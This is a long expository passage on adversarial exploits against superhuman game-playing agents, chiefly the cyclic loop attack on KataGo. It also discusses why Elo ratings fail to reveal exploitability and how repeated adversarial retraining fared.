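Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. The added moves become part of the game history given to KataGo's network, so KataGo appears to have just played a poor move. An opponent who could force KataGo to play chosen moves would also have much easier ways to win.

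The test also provides little evidence about long searches. It counts a mistake only if the 800-visit judge identifies it, sometimes after a hint about the best move. It therefore finds errors that more search can correct, and would miss any that the judge also makes.

### Exploiting AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues tested AlphaZero in realistic games, played from the start against a trained exploiter. They used two versions, each with 800 search visits per move. One version's value head learned to predict the final result, while the other's learned from the agent's own estimate 25 moves later.

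Like the exploiter that beat KataGo, this one predicted its victim's moves using the victim's policy head, without simulating the victim's search. After training directly against the 800-visit agents, it won about 20% of games against the first version and 40% against the second. The second version was stronger, though, winning about 77% of its games against the first.

The team then trained an exploiter against AlphaZero with one visit per move, increasing the visits in stages to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. This raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues report win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, and possibly superhuman.

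The gradual training suggests that search corrects some of an agent's errors and makes the rest harder for an exploiter to discover. An exploiter can overcome that difficulty by learning against a weaker search first, so the win rates of 20% and 40% underestimated how exploitable the agents were.

### KataGo with up to ten million visits

Wang and colleagues also trained their exploiter in stages, increasing KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move. They then tested the finished exploiter against different amounts of search. The patched version in these results could not pass early:

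| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Increasing search from 4,096 to ten million visits per move raised the unpatched KataGo's win rate from 2.7% to 28%. But that is about 2,400 times as much search, and each move then takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

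The last two results are too close to distinguish reliably with 50 games each. The ten-million-visit test also ran 1,024 parts of the search in parallel, compared with ten in the million-visit test. Parallel search tends to weaken play at a given number of visits, so the test may understate the benefit of the extra visits.

The attack works without looking further ahead than KataGo. The exploiter used only 600 visits per move, while KataGo's largest search used about 17,000 times as many. Giving the exploiter more visits did not improve its results and may have worsened them. Pelrine also used the attack without a computer's help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each running 100,000 visits.

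#### Other reasons for the decline

The exploiter wins less often as KataGo searches more, but this drop does not directly measure how much better KataGo judges loops. With more search, KataGo may also build fewer loops, and the exploiter's model of KataGo becomes less accurate because it assumes KataGo plays without search.

The exploiter lost some games because it modelled KataGo poorly. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it had a winning position but made a mistake that let the loop escape. When Wang and colleagues had the exploiter simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the correct move in all five positions. The simulated searches needed between ten and 100,000 visits.

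If the exploiter had gone on to win those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The exploiter's limitations can therefore make KataGo's search look more protective than it is.

### Shallow and deep traps

Search needs the fewest visits to correct an error when the punishment follows quickly. The pass attack won all 160 games in one test against KataGo without search, but only 15% of games when KataGo used eight visits. An exploiter that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at eight visits, but only 8% at 16.

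The gift attack also loses strength at high visit counts, and Tseng and colleagues found that cyclic attacks hold up better.

To test KataGo's judgement of loops directly, Pelrine selected ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. In each, KataGo had its last chance to win. The team then gave it more search. They also tested six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake:

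| KataGo's visits | Correct in the ten selected positions | Correct in the six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo fell for the remaining three-move trap at a million visits, but not at 2.5 million. Even a short sequence can require a large search when the network's estimates steer the search away from it. These positions come from an earlier exploiter that had trained against an opponent using at most 256 visits, so they are probably easier than the ones the finished exploiter produces.

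The exploiter's successful traps were deeper against a larger search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games won by the earlier exploiter with 25 that the finished exploiter won against KataGo with ten million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it in the earlier exploiter's games, and 8.4 moves after in the finished exploiter's games. The gap was only three moves in six of the earlier exploiter's games, but at least five in all of the finished exploiter's games.

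The finished exploiter probably learned to prefer deeper traps by training against larger searches. Selection could also contribute, because the comparison includes only the exploiter's wins, and KataGo with ten million visits would have escaped the shallower traps. The team considers this effect small, since the exploiter won most of its games.

### What a perfect search would require

With unlimited visits, search would correct all of these mistakes. The bonus for a neglected move grows with √*N*, so the search eventually tries every move whose *P* is above zero. Go games must end, so the tree eventually contains finished games, and their actual results outweigh the value head's errors.

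But because this guarantee does not require the network to be accurate, it may require an enormous number of visits. The search has to follow every important line to the end of the game or to positions that the value head evaluates correctly, and visit those positions often enough to change the averages higher up the tree.

In the earlier example, a move with a probability of 0.0001 and a value deficit of 0.3 gets its first visit after four million visits to the position. Suppose the plan needs a second move that looks just as bad, with a forced reply in between. The search tries the second move only after the first has received four million visits. Visits to the first move grow with the square root of the total, so this takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ visits. At ten million visits an hour, the search would need about 700 million years to try the two moves together once.

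Most mistakes are much less extreme, and half a million visits corrected eight of the ten selected positions. Wang and colleagues therefore consider search a useful but insufficient defence. They took five positions from random games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about 100 times as many as programs typically use in computer tournaments. The team thinks larger searches alone are unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

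## Why a rising Elo rating does not show low exploitability

An Elo rating summarises an agent's results against the opponents it has met, while exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against it, even if the two have never played. The rating can therefore climb throughout training while exploitability stays close to its maximum.

### The Elo formula

If A and B have Elo ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the predicted probability that A beats B is

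*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If player A leads player B by 100 points, A's predicted chance of winning, *p*, is 64%. With a 400-point lead, it is 91%. After each game, A's rating changes by *k* × (result − *p*), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *k* is a constant. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The less likely the result, the more the ratings change, but no single game can change either rating by more than *k*.

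In the Elo formula, odds multiply. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so if A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, A's predicted odds against C are 100 to 1. Ratings cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because A would need a higher rating than itself.

Elo can also rank players wrongly when there is no cycle, as *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows with a family of three-player games. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings make each player's predicted total score equal to the actual total, so the ratings depend only on the totals. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each of the others, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. Player 1 wins more often than not against both opponents but totals only 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, while player 2 totals 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40.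 Elo therefore rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 1 will win 39% of their games instead of 55%.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games violate Elo's assumptions, yet Elo still predicted the next result well in chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and other games, often better than more complex systems. But these were games that people or programs had actually played, and such games rarely include an opponent trained to beat one particular player.

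### One opponent in a thousand

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 opponents equally often. It wins 99% of its games against 999 of them and always loses to the last. Its average score is 98.9%, but its exploitability is 0.5, the worst possible.

If all the opponents have the same rating, the agent's developers could raise its own rating in two ways:

| Change to the agent | Gain in Elo points | Exploitability afterwards |
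|---|---|---|
| Halve its losses to the 999 ordinary opponents | 106 | 0.5 |
| Win 99% against the last opponent too | 17 | No longer 0.5 against these opponents |

A team that chose between the two by rating would leave the weakness in place.

### Ratings among relatives

Self-play ratings usually cover a narrow set of opponents, since most of them are earlier versions of the agent. In the extreme case, each version plays only its predecessor. Suppose four successive rock-paper-scissors agents favor rock, paper, scissors, and rock again, and each beats the one before it 90% of the time. Each new agent is then rated 382 Elo points above the last. The fourth agent is identical to the first but is rated 1,145 points higher, and all four are equally exploitable.

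Games between all the versions would reveal this cycle, but the ratings would still depend on how many versions play each style. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding clones, or agents that perform alike, can distort Elo ratings. For example, in a pool of one rock agent, one paper agent and ten scissors agents, with the same 90% win rates and even results between clones, rock scores 83% overall and paper 17%. The best-fitting ratings put rock 515 points above paper, which implies that rock wins 95% of their games, when it actually wins 10%.

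A missing strategy causes more trouble than an overrepresented one. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues use this example in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) to warn that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In KataGo's case, the missing strategy was to deliberately surround loops of stones.

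Games against people widen the pool of opponents, but not necessarily enough to expose a bot's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues list three KataGo bots that played without search and ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the Go server KGS. People there could play a bot repeatedly, adjust to its habits and even study its code and network. Still, the bots' high ranks did not reflect how badly KataGo misjudges loops.

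A better formula would not solve this problem, because no formula can provide information about an opponent that is missing from the results. Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, *u* and *v*, and base the prediction for players *i* and *j* on *u*_i *v*_j − *v*_i *u*_j, which can represent a cycle. Their method predicted results better than Elo in several real games, but it has the same limitation.

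### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

In some games, a rating does measure exploitability. Let φ(*v*, *w*) be agent *v*'s average score against agent *w*, minus 0.5, so that it is positive when *v* wins more than half the time. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if there is a rating *f* such that

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

In such a game, the best response to any agent is the agent with the highest rating. An agent's exploitability is therefore the gap between its rating and the highest possible rating, so it falls as the agent's rating rises.

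A game is cyclic if φ(*v*, *w*), averaged over all opponents *w*, is zero for every agent *v*. Each agent's gains against some opponents then cancel its losses against others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. To find the two parts, take each agent's average φ as its rating *f*, subtract the differences in ratings from φ, and what remains is cyclic. For example, suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are even:

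| φ | against A | against B | against C | Average (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |

The differences between the averages give the transitive part:

| Pair | φ | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| B against C | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

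A has the highest rating, and by ratings alone it should beat C 70% of the time. The cyclic part cancels this advantage exactly.

Balduzzi and colleagues note that self-play relies on transitivity. The larger the cyclic part of the game is among strong agents, the less a high rating can reassure developers.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the cyclic part shrinks as skill rises. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Stronger strategies sit higher up, and the width at each height shows how much strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. They reason that people enjoy games in which practice brings progress and different styles can succeed, but that style matters less among the best players.

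"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide, meaning that strategies there can beat one another in very long cycles. In Go, each player can use the first moves to encode an identity number by placing stones on one half of the board. Both players then use a table fixed in advance to look up who should win, and the loser resigns. Half a board can carry about 1,000 bits, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. These strategies play poorly, since they do not generally try to win. The evidence that the spinning top is narrow at its upper end, among the strongest strategies, comes from experiments rather than the proof.

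#### Measuring the width

For most games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents from conventional search programs. They varied the search depth and random seed, and included some agents that tried to lose. The games included tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 by 3 board, and Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards.

The team then sorted the agents into layers by a method called Nash clustering:

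1. Find an equilibrium for a contest in which each side picks an agent from the pool.
2. Put every agent that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat with the remaining agents until none are left.

In a transitive game without ties, every cluster contains one agent. Rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three. In the board games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest agents, as the hypothesis predicts. But even in 3 by 3 Go, some of the strongest clusters contained several agents. The pattern also does not hold for every game. In Blotto, where players divide forces between battlefields, clusters kept growing as strength increased.

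The team also analysed 900 agents from AlphaStar's training league for StarCraft II and found a similar shape. They caution that this may be because AlphaStar trained each new agent to beat earlier ones. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that the number of non-transitive relations correlates strongly with strength in the AlphaStar data, unlike in Hex.

Apart from the AlphaStar league, none of these samples included agents trained to beat one particular opponent. The experiments therefore support a claim about ordinary search programs on tiny boards, but they could not have found anything like the agent that exploits KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm may produce a very weak strategy that happens to beat the opponent it trained against. They conclude that non-transitivity may be a bigger problem for such algorithms than for people.

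### Non-transitivity in human chess

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using a collection of more than a billion games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS. They divided players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results between each pair of bands. They then applied Nash clustering and counted cycles of three bands in which each beats the next.

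Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and declined on either side. Most players' ratings fall in this range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that non-transitivity may be one reason many players get stuck there. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

The method may exaggerate the decline among strong players. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can never produce a cycle. Such gaps are more likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players. Averaging over a band also hides individual styles, so a player who regularly beats one particular grandmaster would barely affect the data. The study gives some support to the spinning top for typical human play, but little evidence about how exploitable any one player is.

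### KataGo, its exploiter and an amateur

Wang and colleagues cite the spinning-top hypothesis as a reason to expect mostly transitive results in games involving a program as strong as KataGo. Instead, KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat its exploiter, and the exploiter beats KataGo.

Elo ratings can mispredict results because they assume that playing strength is transitive. "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" chained rating differences between several Go programs to estimate KataGo's rating at about 4500 with 512 visits (search steps) per move, compared with 3845 for the top human. By the same arithmetic, the exploiter's 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits puts it at least 620 points higher, above 5100. It should then beat the world's best player more than 99.9% of the time. But a novice on the research team beat the exploiter by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in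 another.

The decomposition shows roughly how large this cycle is. Suppose KataGo scores 3% against the exploiter and 100% against an amateur, and the amateur scores 90% against the exploiter. The cyclic part is then about 0.46 for each pair, close to the maximum of 0.5. The three ratings differ by less than 0.06, and the exploiter has the highest.

If the pool has 98 such amateurs, all evenly matched, KataGo's average rises and the exploiter's falls, which puts KataGo ahead by 0.87. The agents have not changed, and the exploiter still wins 97% of its games against KataGo. Ratings from a pool of ordinary players would not reveal KataGo's weakness.

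#### Does one exploiter refute the hypothesis?

The strict version of the hypothesis, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, does not hold. KataGo, the exploiter and the amateur form a cycle, so they must all share a layer. Any professional who beats the amateur and loses to KataGo must also be in that layer, because a professional in a higher layer would beat KataGo and one in a lower layer would lose to the amateur. That puts nearly the whole range of human skill in one layer.

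Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games do not divide so neatly, so they use Nash clusters, which require only that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any cluster below it. With the win rates above, the first cluster contains all three players. If a professional joins the pool and always beats both the amateur and the exploiter but always loses to KataGo, the professional replaces the amateur there. The exploiter stays in the first cluster, even though it plays at a beginner's level.

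One exploiter therefore widens the top of the game by only a few strategies. One can reasonably defend the hypothesis by saying that it describes strategies people and programs commonly use, and that nobody would play like the exploiter without having trained against KataGo. Nobody has counted all the possible exploiters, so we don't know whether the top would still be narrow if the pool included them.

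Under the hypothesis, cycles also disappear as play approaches a Nash equilibrium. KataGo's exploitability of at least 0.47 shows that it is far from equilibrium, despite its high rating. Even if the hypothesis is right about perfect play and typical players, it does not imply that a particular program stronger than any human has low exploitability.

### A superhuman Diplomacy agent

Strong agents can be highly exploitable in games other than Go, too. In the board game Diplomacy, players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play on a two-player version, France against Austria.

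DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. It scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the side players consider much harder.

Bakhtin and colleagues then froze DORA and trained exploiters against it in three ways:

| Exploiter | Win rate against DORA |
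|---|---|
| General-purpose reinforcement learning | 77.0% |
| DORA's own networks, retrained to beat it | 90.5% |
| The same, but retraining only the value network | 65.7% |

The best exploiter's results show that DORA's exploitability is at least 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.5. When DORA searched for additional candidate moves during play, this exploiter's win rate fell only to 85.8%. The other two exploiters would have given much lower bounds.

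Unlike KataGo's adversary, DORA's best exploiter might simply be a stronger Diplomacy player, in which case there is no cycle. It started as a copy of DORA, and Bakhtin and colleagues did not report games between the exploiters and people. They also note that players must randomise in Diplomacy, and an exploiter does not need to balance its own choices carefully to beat a fixed agent. DORA's results do show that an agent can beat top humans by a wide margin and still lose nine games in ten to another opponent.

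### High-rated Street Fighter agents

Zihan Ding's 2026 Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, compares ratings and exploitability in the same set of agents. The agents play the fighting game Street Fighter II from screen pixels, with both sides controlling the same character. They were trained with five methods, two that used only the current opponent and three that used a population including past opponents. The population methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO (which trains against an equilibrium mixture of past agents), and AlphaStar-style league training.

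The study took the top ten agents from each method, five for each side of the screen, and rated them in a pool that also included the game's built-in computer players. It then froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained a new exploiter against each until its performance levelled off. The exploiters all used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and their win rates are averages over three runs:

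| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league agent's Elo rating is 602 points higher than that of the agent trained at two speeds, which implies that the league agent would win 97% of their games. Yet the league agent's exploiter won 94% of the time and the other agent's exploiter won 96%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On the right side, the agent with the lowest rating was among the hardest to exploit.

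Multi-agent training may have helped a little, since an exploiter won 99% of games on both sides against the starting agent, which had trained only against the built-in player. But nearly all the win rates are above 88%, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. Comparing how much training each exploiter needed might show larger differences.

These agents were not superhuman. The built-in players had ratings of 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, higher than those of most of the trained agents. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with a simple strategy of defending and kicking low at the right moment.

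## Whether more training closes the gaps

Developers can try to remove a blind spot by giving the agent more ordinary self-play, starting some of its games from examples of a known weakness, or repeatedly training new exploiters and teaching the agent to beat them. In Go, longer self-play did not fix KataGo's misjudgement of loops. The other two methods stopped existing exploiters, but researchers kept finding new ones that won.

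### Longer self-play

KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so researchers can check whether an attack on one version works on another. While their exploiter was training, Wang and colleagues tested it against three KataGo networks playing without search: one from early in KataGo's training, one from about a quarter of the way through, and the strongest available in mid-2022.

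The exploiter's first successful attacks beat only the early network, which had trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position. The two later networks mostly resisted these attacks, so ordinary self-play had repaired some errors. But the attack that eventually beat the strongest network also beat the one from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, so the remaining three quarters had not removed this weakness.

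As the exploiter got better at beating the two later networks, its win rate against the early network fell. Wang and colleagues doubt that the early network evaluated the positions better. They think it made more defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group under attack. If so, KataGo lost this accidental protection as it learned to waste fewer moves.

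Internal activations also suggest that ordinary self-play did little to improve the networks' handling of loops, at least late in training. Wang and colleagues compared the activations of nine networks from that period, of which only the last two had trained on loops. On a position with a loop, those two differed much more from the network under attack than the other networks did.

Tests on other versions can mislead because an exploiter may fail against a network that has the same weakness. The gift attack worked much better against its training opponent than against older networks, but Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The exploiter had probably learned to lead only its training opponent into them.

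### Adding examples of loops

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. They wrote these positions by hand, based on the exploiter's strategy. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other loops that KataGo misjudged. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

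This stopped the original exploiter, which lost all 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). The retrained exploiter won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, still by attacking loops but in a slightly different way.

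Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks:

| KataGo network | Network's training, in GPU-days | Exploiter's training, as a share of the network's | Exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits | Exploiter's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before loop training | 21,681 | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
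| December 2023 | 33,482 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The compute counted for each exploiter includes the training of any earlier exploiter it started from. The first ratio is 10%, rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from two exploiters that had beaten the December network to its training data. By May, the cyclic exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift exploiter's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. The cyclic exploiter's win rate fell faster than the original exploiter's had after December 2022, which may mean that KataGo learned new kinds of loop more easily after training on others.

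The exploiter that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of training beyond the May 2023 exploiter, or 0.7% of the network's own training. The new exploiter built larger, more elongated loops, and its win rate was still rising when the team stopped.

Improved exploiters may explain why KataGo appears in the table to become easier to exploit between May 2023 and May 2024. The 2024 exploiter won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the exploiter trained specifically to beat that network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier exploiter had settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

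People could still beat the repaired networks by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine copied both cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network. The narrow version took him more than 20 attempts with KataGo at 512 visits, because KataGo kept detecting the danger. He won by threatening a valuable capture elsewhere in the same group, which diverted KataGo from the loop. The version with larger loops worked on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

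### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether repeated retraining would eventually leave no weaknesses for an exploiter to find. They started with the June 2022 network and the original exploiter. In each round, they trained the network against the latest exploiter until its win rate levelled off, then trained the exploiter against the improved network. The network played 18% of its training games against the exploiter, a much larger share than in KataGo's own loop training, and the rest against itself. Nobody had to write positions by hand.

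As the network learned each defence, it was soon winning more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the exploiter it was training on, although it rarely reached 100%. Learning the nine defences took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine new exploiters took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

The network also retained its defences against earlier attacks. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the exploiters from all earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. The contest therefore did not cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and forgetting cannot explain why new attacks kept working.

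The new exploiters all attacked loops, but the loops differed in size, location and especially the stones inside them. One exploiter built a very large group inside the loop. Two others used kos, fights in which the players can keep recapturing single stones. The last built a small diamond of stones, which the network surrounded with a square. These differences are minor to a person, and someone who could defend against one attack could almost certainly defend against the others.

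#### Tests of the final network

After the ninth repair, the team trained a ninth new exploiter but did not train the network against it. They also trained two exploiters that had never played the networks from earlier rounds. One started from the finished original exploiter, and the other from an earlier copy saved before the original had settled on attacking loops. Both learned new cyclic attacks.

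| Exploiter | Training, as a share of the network's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round exploiter | 26% | not reported | 59% | 42% |
| Fresh exploiter from the early copy | 5% | 81% | 4% | not reported |
| Fresh exploiter from the finished original | 9% | 91% | 5% | not reported |

Despite the repairs, the first fresh exploiter won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less training than the original exploiter had needed to beat the unrepaired network. But the original had then quickly learned to beat larger searches, while the fresh exploiter stopped improving and almost always lost at 4,096 visits. Repeated repair had made search a much better defence against this kind of attack, though not against the ninth-round exploiter.

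A network can still be exploitable even if an exploiter struggles against it. The fifth, sixth and eighth exploiters did poorly when their opponents used more than a small amount of search, but the ninth also beat the networks that had resisted those three. Developers who stopped after the eighth round could easily have concluded that the repairs had worked.

The final network also seems to have become weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 network it started from won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues were willing to accept some loss of strength because their priority was to make the network harder to exploit.

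### Whether the repairs can add up

Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of compute. Their exploiter needed more compute for each gain in win rate against the May 2023 network than against the original. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Repairs take little compute once someone has an exploiter, so a faster way to train varied exploiters would remove the main bottleneck.

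Wu's description of cyclic fights gives a reason to doubt that more training will close the gaps. The loop can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled. The loop may be racing to capture another group, and the number of liberties each group has can vary. There may also be kos, or even a second loop inside the first. Wu expects any one exploiter to find one or two of KataGo's errors more or less arbitrarily and concentrate on them, leaving the rest undiscovered.

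These features can combine in many ways. If eight of them had three possible values each, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, kinds of loop. If KataGo misjudged all of them and each repair fixed only one kind, nine repairs would leave more than 99.8% of the kinds unfixed. If each repair fixed a different 1,000 kinds, seven repairs would be enough.

So the disagreement is mainly about how far each repair generalises. KataGo handles ordinary fights between groups very well, even though these also vary in a huge number of ways, so the number of possible fights is not a problem in itself. Wu's explanation is that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to loops.

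The nine rounds support Wu's view, because each time the network had learned to beat all the earlier attacks, it lost to a new one that looked nearly the same to a person. But nine attacks is a small number. Each new exploiter took about 570 GPU-days on average, so 1,000 of them would take roughly 26 times as much compute as the June 2022 network. That would be very expensive for an open-source project but not impossible, and nobody has tried it.

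### Evidence from 2026

#### Removing a player's options

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied a different kind of attack on self-play agents. The attacker learns which legal actions to take away from the victim in each situation, such as the option to raise with a strong poker hand, but does not play the game itself. The games were small poker variants and two grid games.

In Leduc hold'em, an agent that normally averaged +0.05 a hand dropped to −0.58 when the attacker removed actions only after training. When the agent continued to train with those restrictions, its average fell to −2.65. Retraining it from scratch gave a similar result, −2.71. In a larger version of the game, another agent showed no sign of recovery after 15,000 more training games.

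More training could not restore the agents' missing options, and the opponent was also learning to exploit the restrictions. Kujur found in an even smaller poker game that the damage was somewhat greater when the opponent kept learning than when it stayed fixed.

Kujur's experiments show that training may not compensate for a loss of options. They provide little evidence about whether training can correct a blind spot, where the rules have not changed and the victim can still make the right move but misjudges the situation.

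#### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 victory over KataGo in July 2026 is better evidence of KataGo's strength than of its blind spots. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though he received a two-stone handicap. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), he had never won a two-stone practice game against AI and needed three stones to have a chance.

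Shin lost the first game after KataGo's opening upset his preparation and the program took advantage of his slight mistake at move 90. He won the second by 4.5 points after playing the "flying dagger", the corner opening that earlier programs misplayed. But according to 羊城晚报, he chose it to fill the board quickly and leave KataGo less room to catch up.

Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a territorial game with no fierce middle-game fighting, which fits his stated plan to avoid fights and protect his lead.

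Neither outlet mentions a loop or any other exploit. Shin's plan was almost the opposite of the cyclic attack, in which the exploiter lets KataGo build a large lead and then captures a huge group. His wins show that KataGo could not reliably overcome a two-stone handicap when it had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. They don't show whether KataGo still misjudges loops.

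#### Ke Jie's remarks

Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play very badly. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports that he called this exploiting a bug rather than winning on strength. He said that researchers first used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, that people then learned to do the same, and that the method could work even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap.

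This closely matches the history of the cyclic attack, including Pelrine's win after giving KataGo nine stones. But the article includes no game record and does not identify the version of any program that lost. Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about the bug in 2017, but nobody can test that claim with a new match against the program he faced. His remarks are better read as an account of the known weakness than as evidence that current programs still have it.

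#### Current KataGo networks

No one appears to have published a new attack on any KataGo network released since May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because that would have required adapting their software. KataGo has since adopted transformers as well. The published win rates therefore do not measure how exploitable KataGo's strongest networks are today.

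### The cost of attack as training grows

A series of comparable attacks could show whether training is closing the gaps. Let *C* be the compute used to train an agent, and let *A*(*C*) be the least compute needed to train an exploiter that wins at least half its games against the agent while using no more compute per move. Tseng and colleagues call *A*(*C*)/*C* the agent's relative training-compute robustness. This ratio should never exceed 1, because an attacker could use *C* to repeat the agent's training and get an equally strong player.

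Suppose *A* grows in proportion to *C*^*b*, and the cheapest successful attack initially costs 10% as much as training the agent. Doubling the agent's training would then have these effects:

| *b* | Attack's cost compared with before | Attack's cost as a share of the agent's training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 7% |
| 1 | 2 times | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 14% |

If *b* is 0, more training does not make the agent any harder to exploit. If *b* is between 0 and 1, attacks need more compute as training increases, but a shrinking fraction of the compute used to train the agent. That fraction rises towards 1 only if *b* is above 1. A fraction of 1 means that no attack takes less compute than training an equally good player. With *b* = 1.5, raising the fraction from 10% to 100% would take 100 times as much training.

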